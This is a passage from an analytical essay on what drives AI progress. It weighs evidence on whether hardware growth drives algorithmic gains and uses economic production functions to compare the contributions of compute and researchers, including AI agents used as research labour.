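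Patel, who interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu, doubted that each capability needs so much compute. Turning a language model into a chatbot or a reasoning model took perhaps 1 percent more compute than the model had already used, and teaching it to act independently might take just as little. They replied that these steps only look easy in hindsight. Nobody could have built a reasoning model in 2015, because it depended on years of work on larger models, better data and faster hardware.

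Events since then support Patel's view to some extent. Working coherently for longer was one of the missing capabilities, and time horizons rose from 40 minutes for o1 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in little more than a year. Training compute is very unlikely to have grown a thousandfold in that time. But tidy software tasks are only part of what was meant by Erdil and Besiroglu, who had said that new abilities would have to work far beyond specific software environments.

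### Whether the rule has failed

The slower prediction, that AI would cover only 3.5 to 7 percent of the distance in fourteen years, now looks wrong. It assumes that AI would advance no faster after 2012 than in the previous twenty years, when most of Hanson's experts saw their fields cover 5 or 10 percent of the distance. Since 2012, AI has gone from labelling photographs to completing programming tasks that take an expert most of a day or longer. For the prediction to be right, this would have to be less progress than AI made between 1992 and 2012.

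The compute version is harder to reject. Including the experts' original 5 to 10 percent, it implies that AI has covered 20 to 40 percent of the distance that remained in 1992. An AI that does well on software tasks with clear answers, does poorly on work that needs judgment and automates few whole jobs could be at 30 percent or at 60 percent. We could reject the rule if AI had already reached human level in most fields, or if a billion times more compute had produced almost no progress.

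Looking at fields separately tests the rule more sharply. In 2013, Claire Cardie answered 20 percent for natural language processing. After nine more orders of magnitude of compute, the rule raises that to about 80 percent, which is quite plausible for today's language models. It raises Melanie Mitchell's 5 percent for analogical reasoning to 20 percent and keeps Aaron Dollar's answer for robotic grasping below 4 percent. Asking the same people again would show whether they think their fields have moved that far. If Mitchell now said 60 percent, the rule would have failed in her field.

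If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will use a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4 by about the end of 2029. Under the rule, AI would cover only another 5 to 10 percent of the distance in that time, so the rule would be clearly wrong if AI could do most remote jobs by then.

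## Experiments and records on whether hardware drives algorithms

Daniel_Eth's view that better hardware leads to better algorithms goes back to a coincidence Hanson noticed in 2013. In his Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, he wrote that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and that almost nothing except algorithms had improved so quickly. The growth rate of algorithms seemed to be well within a factor of two of hardware's.

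This surprised him because chips and algorithms are developed so differently. Huge companies develop chips in large, tightly coordinated research programmes, while algorithms mostly come from many people working on a small scale, who concentrate on their own kind of problem and copy each other's tricks.

### Why hardware and algorithms might improve together

Hanson seems to have preferred the explanation that hardware limits how many ideas people can try, and he saw problems with his other three. One was that hardware and algorithms are both digital, which makes formal reasoning about them easier, but plenty of other digital technologies improve slowly. Another was that better programming tools may have helped both, since chip designers and programmers both rely on software, but people who describe either field rarely give the tools much credit. The third was that new algorithms might make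 each generation of chips possible, but that was not what Hanson had heard.

In a later note, he added that people might already know better algorithms that only work well on bigger machines. For example, a simple method of processing n records might take n² steps, and a cleverer one 1,000n. With 100 records, the simple method takes 10,000 steps and the clever one 100,000, so someone who only ever had a small computer would be right to ignore the clever one. With a million records, the clever method is a thousand times faster.

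Hardware and algorithms could therefore improve together because more computing power lets people test more ideas, because some known ideas bring gains only on larger machines, or because something else, such as money or better tools, speeds up both. If compute stopped growing, researchers could still test as many ideas each year as they do now, so progress from testing would slow but continue. Gains that depend on larger machines would stop at once. If a common cause drives both, a stall in chip manufacturing need not affect algorithms at all.

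When Hanson wrote, chips' serial speed (running one step after another) was growing more slowly, but their parallel performance (running many steps at once) was still improving. He predicted that if hardware drives algorithmic progress, serial algorithms would improve more slowly from then on, while parallel algorithms would keep their pace. He expected algorithms to slow by a comparable amount once parallel hardware slows too.

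### The record in older fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a report for the research institute MIRI, collected records of programs that solve logic problems (SAT solvers), play chess and Go, simulate physics, factor large numbers, solve planning problems with whole-number choices, and learn from data. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. In a draft that Hanson quotes, Grace attributed to hardware about half of the progress in chess over four decades and in Go over three, although the chess estimates were very noisy. The improvements were mostly small and formed a fairly smooth curve. Either steadily improving hardware or many people independently making small contributions would produce such a curve.

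The coincidence may be weaker than it looks, because people tend to remember the fields where algorithms did well. Grace chose some of the physics simulations after the fact because better software had sped them up. AI Impacts notes that integer programming problems also attracted attention because algorithms for them had improved, and that progress on other optimisation problems has been less consistent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) describes a broader survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. Many had stagnated, but for problems with a million items, 30 to 43 percent of the families had improved faster than hardware.

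This variety is some evidence against the view that hardware holds algorithms back, since faster machines were available to everyone. But some of the families that stagnated may already have been close to the best that mathematics allows. Sherry and Thompson also found that better algorithms mattered more for larger problems, as we'd expect if larger machines make known ideas worth using.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared the contributions of hardware and algorithms directly by running SAT solvers from 2019 on machines from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on machines from 2019. Ho and colleagues report that both combinations solved a similar number of problems. The new solvers were evidently better even on old machines, so larger machines cannot have been the main reason for their improvement. But their developers had spent twenty years testing ideas on faster and faster computers,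 so Hanson's preferred explanation could still be right.

Programs that solve planning problems allow a rough check of his prediction. In one of Hanson's examples, computers came to solve a production-planning problem 43 million times faster over 15 years. Faster chips contributed a factor of about 1,000, or 58 percent a year, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000, or a doubling every year. Koch and colleagues later compared programs from around 2001 with programs from 2020. Over that period, hardware became only 20 times faster, or 17 percent a year. Algorithms became 9 times faster for one class of problems (12 percent a year) and 50 times faster for another (23 percent a year).

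So progress in algorithms did slow when progress in hardware did. But the production-planning example probably became well known because it was so impressive, and programmers may have run out of easy improvements. Koch and colleagues' averages may also understate recent progress. In one recent benchmark, 62 percent of the problems had once taken more than a day to solve, and by 2020 they took under two minutes on average.

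### A 22,000-fold gain in language models

Ho and colleagues collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used a scaling law like the one in Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", but let each parameter and each piece of training text count for more every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

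If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved the models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Others often give the 22,000-fold figure for 2012 to 2023.

Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues note that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, partly because early researchers never trained models with that much compute. Their formula also assumes that algorithms improve by the same factor every year, whatever the size of the model. It can measure how fast algorithms improved but cannot show whether hardware was the reason.

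Methods and hardware both improved in these years while spending grew. The compute used to train notable models rose about fourfold a year, while computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year. Most of the growth in compute therefore came from higher spending, and companies that spent more on chips could also hire more researchers. A common cause for the growth in compute and the better methods is at least as plausible here as in the older fields.

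If larger training runs speed up algorithmic progress, that progress should have accelerated when language models suddenly grew in 2018 and 2019. Ho and colleagues compared the rates of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was always at least slightly faster afterwards, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They had too little data to detect a moderate acceleration.

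### Taking the innovations out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, the MIT FutureTech researchers mentioned earlier, tried to find out which innovations made up the 22,000. They trained small transformers, reversing one improvement at a time, such as a newer way of representing word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so testing improvements one at a time can exaggerate their total effect.

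Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Including other people's estimates for these brings the gain to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They found most of the rest by training models of different sizes. The error of transformers fell faster with compute than the error of LSTMs did. Old and new transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements had little to do with it. If C is the training compute in FLOP, and we subtract the error that no model can avoid, their results are approximately:

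LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: error = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTMs and transformers perform equally well at about 10^13 FLOP of training compute. An LSTM needs about 15 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP, and roughly 200 times as much to match one trained with 10^19 FLOP. These ratios are approximate because the exponents are rounded. Neither method has been improved between the two comparisons, but someone who compared each year's largest transformer with an LSTM would see the efficiency gain rise every year and could easily mistake this for a series of new inventions.

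Gundlach and colleagues find that this apparent progress amounts to about 63 percent a year when training runs grow at their historical rate. The progress is zero if they compare the same models with an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM.

The other major scale-dependent innovation was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found, with a model called Chinchilla, that training data should grow as fast as model size. Following the older advice does more harm as models become very large.

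Extrapolating these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 conference abstract gives a total of 6,930-fold and a share of close to 90 percent, so the share varies much less than the total.

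The total depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, the estimate becomes 485-fold or nearly 36,000-fold, even when the curves match at 10^16 FLOP. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs.

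Even so, this is the best evidence that larger machines make known ideas more effective. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues find a gain of about 20-fold over roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold gain hardware would make in ten years if it doubled every two. Their estimate could understate the role of scale because, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out, it counts mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two. Other studies have found that these models gave a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both studies the gain grew with compute.

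### A test at two sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) predicted which methods would need a lot of compute, then tested their predictions. They trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and measured each method's compute gain. A gain of 2 means the model needed half as much compute as the baseline, and a gain below 1 means it needed more. Epoch AI published an account of the work as a guest post.

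| Method | Expected to need scale? | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | No | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention worked better on the larger model, as predicted, but neither improved on a model without it. The methods that should have worked equally well at any size lost much of their advantage on the larger model. If this trend continued, they would soon be useless, yet developers use rotary encoding and layer normalisation, or close relatives, in very large models. The experiments compared only two similar sizes and stopped training long before the models had finished learning, so the results are not a reliable guide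 to large models.

The choice of methods was also a problem, because multi-query attention mainly speeds up producing answers, by a factor of about 12 in one part of the original model, and the experiment measured only training. Sanderson and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from other people's results, which they use to estimate a gain of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models, compared with less than 2-fold each for layer normalisation and rotary encoding. This again suggests that the most valuable methods need scale, but it doesn't show that researchers needed large machines to find them.

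### How much compute the inventors used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identifies 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for all the experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute because they perform the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

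Showing that transformers work took little compute, so hardware did not prevent anyone from doing it earlier. The experiments reported in "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight graphics chips. The basic version took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, less than seven times as much as AlexNet. AlexNet's two graphics cards could have done that many operations in about five weeks in 2012, five years before anyone published the idea, though fitting the model into their memory might have been harder.

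Hanson's explanation is about the ideas that fail, though. If people have to try a hundred architectures to find one like the transformer, the compute used in the successful experiment is a poor measure of the compute used in the whole search. Barnett could count only published experiments, and he warns that researchers may have used much more compute on failures and early exploration. He also left out the proprietary methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which often work at the largest scales.

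Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, the compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. This may be because the remaining ideas require larger tests, or because researchers use whatever hardware they have. But frontier training runs grew faster, so the tests became smaller relative to them. That is hard to reconcile with the view that researchers can recognise good ideas only by testing them at full size.

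Small tests can still mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many changes look good on small models but not on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, abandoning a method that would have worked with more compute. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, thinks researchers can often extrapolate from smaller experiments. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now takes dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers can get.

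Barnett concludes that a cap on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is more compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results than it first appears, because a small group can invent a method on a few chips even though its largest benefits may appear only when someone trains a model with a thousand times as much compute. A cap would mostly not stop people from inventing methods, but it would prevent many of the benefits.

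### Progress without larger training runs

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, the rate Cotra relied on. The newer programs therefore needed only about 10^16 FLOP, which was easily available in 2012. As with SAT solvers, the new methods worked with the amounts of compute used earlier, so larger training runs cannot explain the gain.

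Recent language models have caught up with older ones even faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a common scale and used it to estimate how quickly training became more efficient. An article from Epoch AI compares their estimate with others, including those of Aaron Scher at MIRI and of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker:

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
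|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 16-fold (median), 20-fold (best guess) | 2 to 200 |

(Ho and colleagues' range is wider than in their paper because it includes later data.)

Anson Ho, who led the work on language models and wrote the Epoch AI article, guesses that training becomes 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He has limited trust in any of these estimates. One method is to pick a level of performance and measure how much less compute later models need to reach it, but this gives absurd results if only a few models qualify. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, training would become more than 200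 million times as efficient in a year. Whitfill has also pointed out that companies with better methods may use more or less compute than their rivals, and that correcting for this could make the growth rate in Ho's 2024 study up to nine times slower.

Comparing two models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates that this implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, or about 30- to 3,000-fold over five years. Both models are transformers, so the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs cannot explain the gain.

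Better data explains part of what is counted as algorithmic progress. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge objects to counting every gain that doesn't come from compute as an improvement in algorithms. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add material written by other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by taking a typical training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and training small models with different combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data was worth a factor of 12 and the improvement in recipes a factor of 3.7.

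The newest recipe and data together gained 57 percent a year, or about 15-fold in six years. That is far slower than most estimates for larger models, but these gains required no increase in training compute. Hardware may still have helped people find them, because people usually choose a filter by training models on the filtered text and comparing the results. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text without much harm. If so, holding compute constant would overstate the importance of better data at the frontier.

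They also think their experiment understates the value of the recipes, because the main benefit of better model designs was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, running out of memory or becoming impossibly slow. If so, algorithms drove the growth of compute as well as the other way around, since companies would not have bought so many chips without being able to use them in a single run.

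Some apparent progress at small scale depends on large models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model. If developers could no longer train better large models, they would eventually run out of better models to distil.

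The gains from post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, are just as hard to attribute. Single methods have often improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and early reasoning models gained roughly 10-fold on science and mathematics tests. The 22,000 figure excludes these gains. Forethought thinks these methods probably also work better at scale, since a model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain changes with compute for transformers and LSTMs, but nobody has done so for post-training.

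### Someone still had to invent the transformer

Without the transformer, growth in compute would have brought much smaller gains. According to Gundlach and colleagues' fits, an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP would only match a transformer trained with a few hundred times less compute. The size of the gain depended on hardware, but the gain also required an idea that nobody had until years after machines could have run it.

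Forethought's best reply is that more compute makes such ideas harder to miss. If nobody had tried a transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, while a good one would beat it by a factor of 1,000. Its inventors would therefore need much less skill to notice the improvement. This supports Daniel_Eth's view that a field of constant size with ever larger machines might find the next such method only slightly later than a growing field would.

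Someone would still have to try the method, however. We have only two well-studied examples of large gains that depend on scale, and we can't tell from them how many more such methods exist or how many people it takes to find one. Economists have tried to measure researchers' contribution statistically, but none of the experiments on language models varied the number of people looking for ideas.

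Developers who already use transformers also gain nothing extra from the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, because it is part of the benefit they get from training a larger model. If researchers found no new methods from now on, more compute would still produce better models, and their advantage over LSTMs would still grow every year, but the algorithms would be no better than today's.

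## Economic estimates of what researchers contribute

Economists use budgets and growth rates to estimate how much researchers contribute to progress in AI. Their main tool is a production function, a formula for how much a combination of inputs produces. In AI research, experiment compute, C, and researchers' labour, L, together produce research effort, R, which leads to better algorithms.

### What follows from growth rates alone

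The simplest formula is the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = C^a × L^(1−a)

The exponent a is the weight of compute. If a is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in either compute or researchers raises research effort by 0.5 percent.

Suppose the weights are equal, experiment compute triples every year, and the number of researchers grows by 20 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute grows by ln 3, or 1.10, and researchers by ln 1.2, or 0.18. Research effort grows by the average of the two, 0.64, or a factor of 1.9 a year. A plateau in the number of researchers would reduce this logarithmic growth by 0.09, or 14 percent, while a plateau in compute would reduce it by 0.55, or 86 percent.

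Daniel_Eth could therefore be right that a plateau in researchers would matter less than one in compute, even if Hanson is wrong that hardware drives progress in algorithms. In this example, compute and researchers are equally important, so halving either would do the same damage. A plateau in compute is worse only because compute was growing six times as fast. So even accurate survey answers about halved inputs would not tell us how the two plateaus compare, unless we also knew how fast each input was growing.

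### Reading the weights from budgets

A company that wants the most research for its money will move spending from salaries to chips as long as an extra dollar buys more research when spent on chips. With a Cobb-Douglas function, it stops when compute's share of the budget equals a, the exponent on compute. Economists therefore use spending shares as weights, but the weights depend heavily on whose budget they use.

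Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used the payroll share in the American research and development industry, which gives researchers a weight of about 0.8 and compute 0.2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives labour a weight of 0.7, based on official US figures on research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at AI companies instead and guessed that 59 to 75 percent of research money goes to compute, which leaves researchers a weight of about a third.

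The table shows how much of the growth in research effort would disappear if the number of researchers plateaued. One column uses the growth rates from the example, and the other uses Ho and Whitfill's rates for OpenAI since late 2022, which are about 3.7-fold a year for compute and 2.3-fold for staff.

| Weight of researchers | Basis | Growth lost, example rates | Growth lost, OpenAI's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
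| 0.8 | US research industry (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 40% | 72% |
| 0.7 | US research spending (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 28% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Equal weights | 14% | 40% |
| 0.33 | AI company budgets (Ho and Whitfill) | 8% | 24% |

Researchers matter more than compute only where a plateau in researchers would remove more than 50 percent of the growth, because a plateau in compute would remove the rest. This happens when researchers have a high weight and hiring is fast. But that combination assumes the budget of a typical research company, which may own few chips, and the growth of a company that spends most of its research money on chips. The bottom row is the most realistic for the leading AI companies.

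Douglas and Verstyuk tested their weights against history. The stock of computing power in the United States doubled about every two years, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled every ten. This fits a weight of 0.2 on compute, at which five doublings of compute produce one doubling of research. They conclude that cheaper computing was the main cause of progress in AI and that people underrate the contribution of researchers. The two conclusions are compatible because an input with a small weight can still contribute most of the growth if it grows fast enough. At these rates, though, researchers would have contributed as much as compute if their number had grown by only 9 percent a year.

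The match is looser for measures closer to actual ability. Scores on machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing rose, a change their compute figures don't include. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If the compute available for AI research doubled every six months, as it did for the largest training runs, then with a weight of 0.2 on compute, growth in compute alone would double scores every two and a half years.

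### How fast the leading companies hire

Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown far faster than 20 percent a year. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees within a year, apparently 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

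OpenAI's headcount growth has since slowed a little. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 during 2026. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* gives a starting figure of roughly 4,500, so the planned growth is about 1.8-fold. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If researchers have a weight of a third, a hiring freeze at OpenAI in 2026 would have removed about a fifth of the growth in its research effort.

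Many of the new employees don't do research. OpenAI was hiring to sell more products to businesses, and Epoch AI found job advertisements at the leading companies shifting toward sales and toward technical staff who help clients use AI. Epoch AI also warns in its *AI companies* database that staff counts are not comparable between companies. OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. If researchers are a shrinking share of employees, their number has grown more slowly than the staff counts, and a plateau in their number would matter less.

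Daniel_Eth was also talking about the whole field. A researcher who leaves a university for OpenAI adds to OpenAI's staff but not to the world's supply of AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill think both researchers and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. No equally good figure exists for researchers, but their number can hardly have doubled every year, since training one takes several years. The example's 20 percent may be closer to the field's actual rate than OpenAI's rate is.

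### When ideas get harder to find

Research effort has to keep growing just to keep progress steady. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, as Cunningham and colleagues note in their summary of the evidence. Most models of AI research use a formula from the economist Charles Jones to describe it. In suitable units:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. For A to grow at a constant rate, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so A's growth rate is λ/β times R's.

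Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's research effort grew by about 1.15 a year on this scale. Algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1, or threefold, a year, so λ/β is about 0.95. Efficiency growth would eventually have slowed to 2.3-fold a year if the staff had stopped growing, or to 1.3-fold if experiment compute had stopped growing instead. Neither slowdown would have been immediate, because the existing researchers would still have been finding improvements with the existing chips.

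If both inputs plateau, progress slows but never stops. If λ and β both equal 1 and efficiency is initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, ten years of constant research effort make algorithms about 12 times as efficient. If research effort instead grew fast enough to maintain the tripling, they would become 59,000 times as efficient.

Larger training runs also improve AI directly, which makes the researchers' share of total progress smaller still. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) first assumed that compute was the only input to research, so halving its growth would halve the growth of METR's time horizons. When they added researchers to the model, time-horizon growth fell by about 45 percent instead of 50. This implies that growth in the number of researchers accounted for only about a tenth of the progress.

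The effects these estimates attribute to research could be effects of compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the estimates all come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, and some of the better algorithms worked only because of that growth. OpenAI also uses ideas from outside, so its own staff and chips are only part of what produced its algorithms.

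### If compute cannot replace people

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that enough compute can make up for any shortage of researchers. A more general formula drops this assumption. With equal weights, it is:

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to R = 2/(1/C + 1/L). Suppose both inputs start at 1 and the number of researchers plateaus. Tripling compute raises research effort to 1.5, and tripling it again raises it to 1.8, but no amount of compute can raise it above 2.

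The table uses the earlier growth rates, with compute tripling every year and researchers growing by 20 percent. Research effort starts at 1.

| | σ = 1, after 3 years | σ = 1, after 10 years | σ = 0.5, after 3 years | σ = 0.5, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs grow | 6.8 | 605 | 3.2 | 12.4 |
| Researchers plateau | 5.2 | 243 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Compute plateaus | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

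After ten years, a plateau in compute is about a hundred times as damaging as a plateau in researchers if the elasticity is 1, but the two are almost equally damaging if it is 0.5. So Daniel_Eth's comparison may hold for only a few years, because growing compute makes researchers the scarce input.

The starting point also matters when the elasticity is low. If C started at 100 instead of 1, a ten-year plateau in compute would hardly slow research, while a plateau in researchers would almost stop research from growing. But then nearly the whole research budget would go to salaries. AI companies seem to spend most of their research budgets on compute, so researchers are probably not that scarce yet.

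With equal weights and σ below 1, unlimited compute can multiply the research effort of a fixed number of researchers by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This cap rises quickly as σ approaches 1. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the opposite case, unlimited AI labour with fixed compute. With ρ at −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), software progress becomes about 30 times as fast. The formula is symmetrical, so unlimited compute would help a fixed research staff by about as much. A long plateau in researchers would be a disaster if the cap were 2, but might not matter for many years if it were 30.

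### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, to compare research compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2 percent more of it per employee, the elasticity is 2.

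The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This suggests that compute replaces researchers easily. If so, a plateau in researchers would hardly matter as long as compute kept growing.

The second estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. It measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its latest models. Models grew faster than computation became cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Spending still shifted from wages toward experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers or experiments contributes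 nothing unless the other also increases.

Other samples and methods gave estimates between 0.89 and 2.77 for the first version, and between −0.77 and 0.13 for the second. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but the 0.89 estimate, which came from a different way of calculating the price of compute, is below 1. A value of 0.89 would mean that a fixed research staff eventually limits progress even in the first version, though only after research effort had grown about 300-fold.

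The first version has better data but fails a basic check. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. The second version relies on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments a company could run constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

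Oddly, the second version implies that a plateau in compute would hold back the models without making research on algorithms any harder. A company that stops getting more compute also stops training larger models, so it can still run as many full-size experiments as before. If this version is right, hardware limits the search for better algorithms much less than Hanson thought.

Another approach is to ask researchers how a change in compute would affect their speed. If someone says they would work 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, the Cobb-Douglas weight of compute is log10 2.5, or 0.4. If they say three times slower, it is 0.48. Asking about increases as well as cuts would reveal the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, research is 3.2 times slower with a tenth of the compute and 3.2 times faster with ten times the compute. With an elasticity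 of 0.5, the same cut makes it 5.5 times slower, but the increase makes it only 1.8 times faster.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. They would prefer an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and compute, but admit that it would be expensive.

### AI systems as research staff

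So far, L has meant people. Whitfill and Wu also consider an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Total labour is then the number of people plus the number of AI copies the company can run. The company can run more copies by getting more chips or by using better software to fit more copies on the same chips. It could therefore stop hiring and still have more research labour every year.

AI systems already do part of this work. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a day. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at the prices customers pay. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has recently doubled about every month, far faster than any company can hire.

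Running time is a poor measure of work, though. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug counts as much as one that spends them designing a successful experiment. If an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a human workday, adding 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday increases research labour by 31 percent, about as much as half a year of OpenAI's planned hiring. If the two are worth the same, research labour roughly quadruples.

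The evidence from Anthropic has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that surveyed staff thought AI made them about four times as productive. But lines of code don't measure quality, and people may misjudge their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated a gain of only 1.4- to 2-fold, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers.

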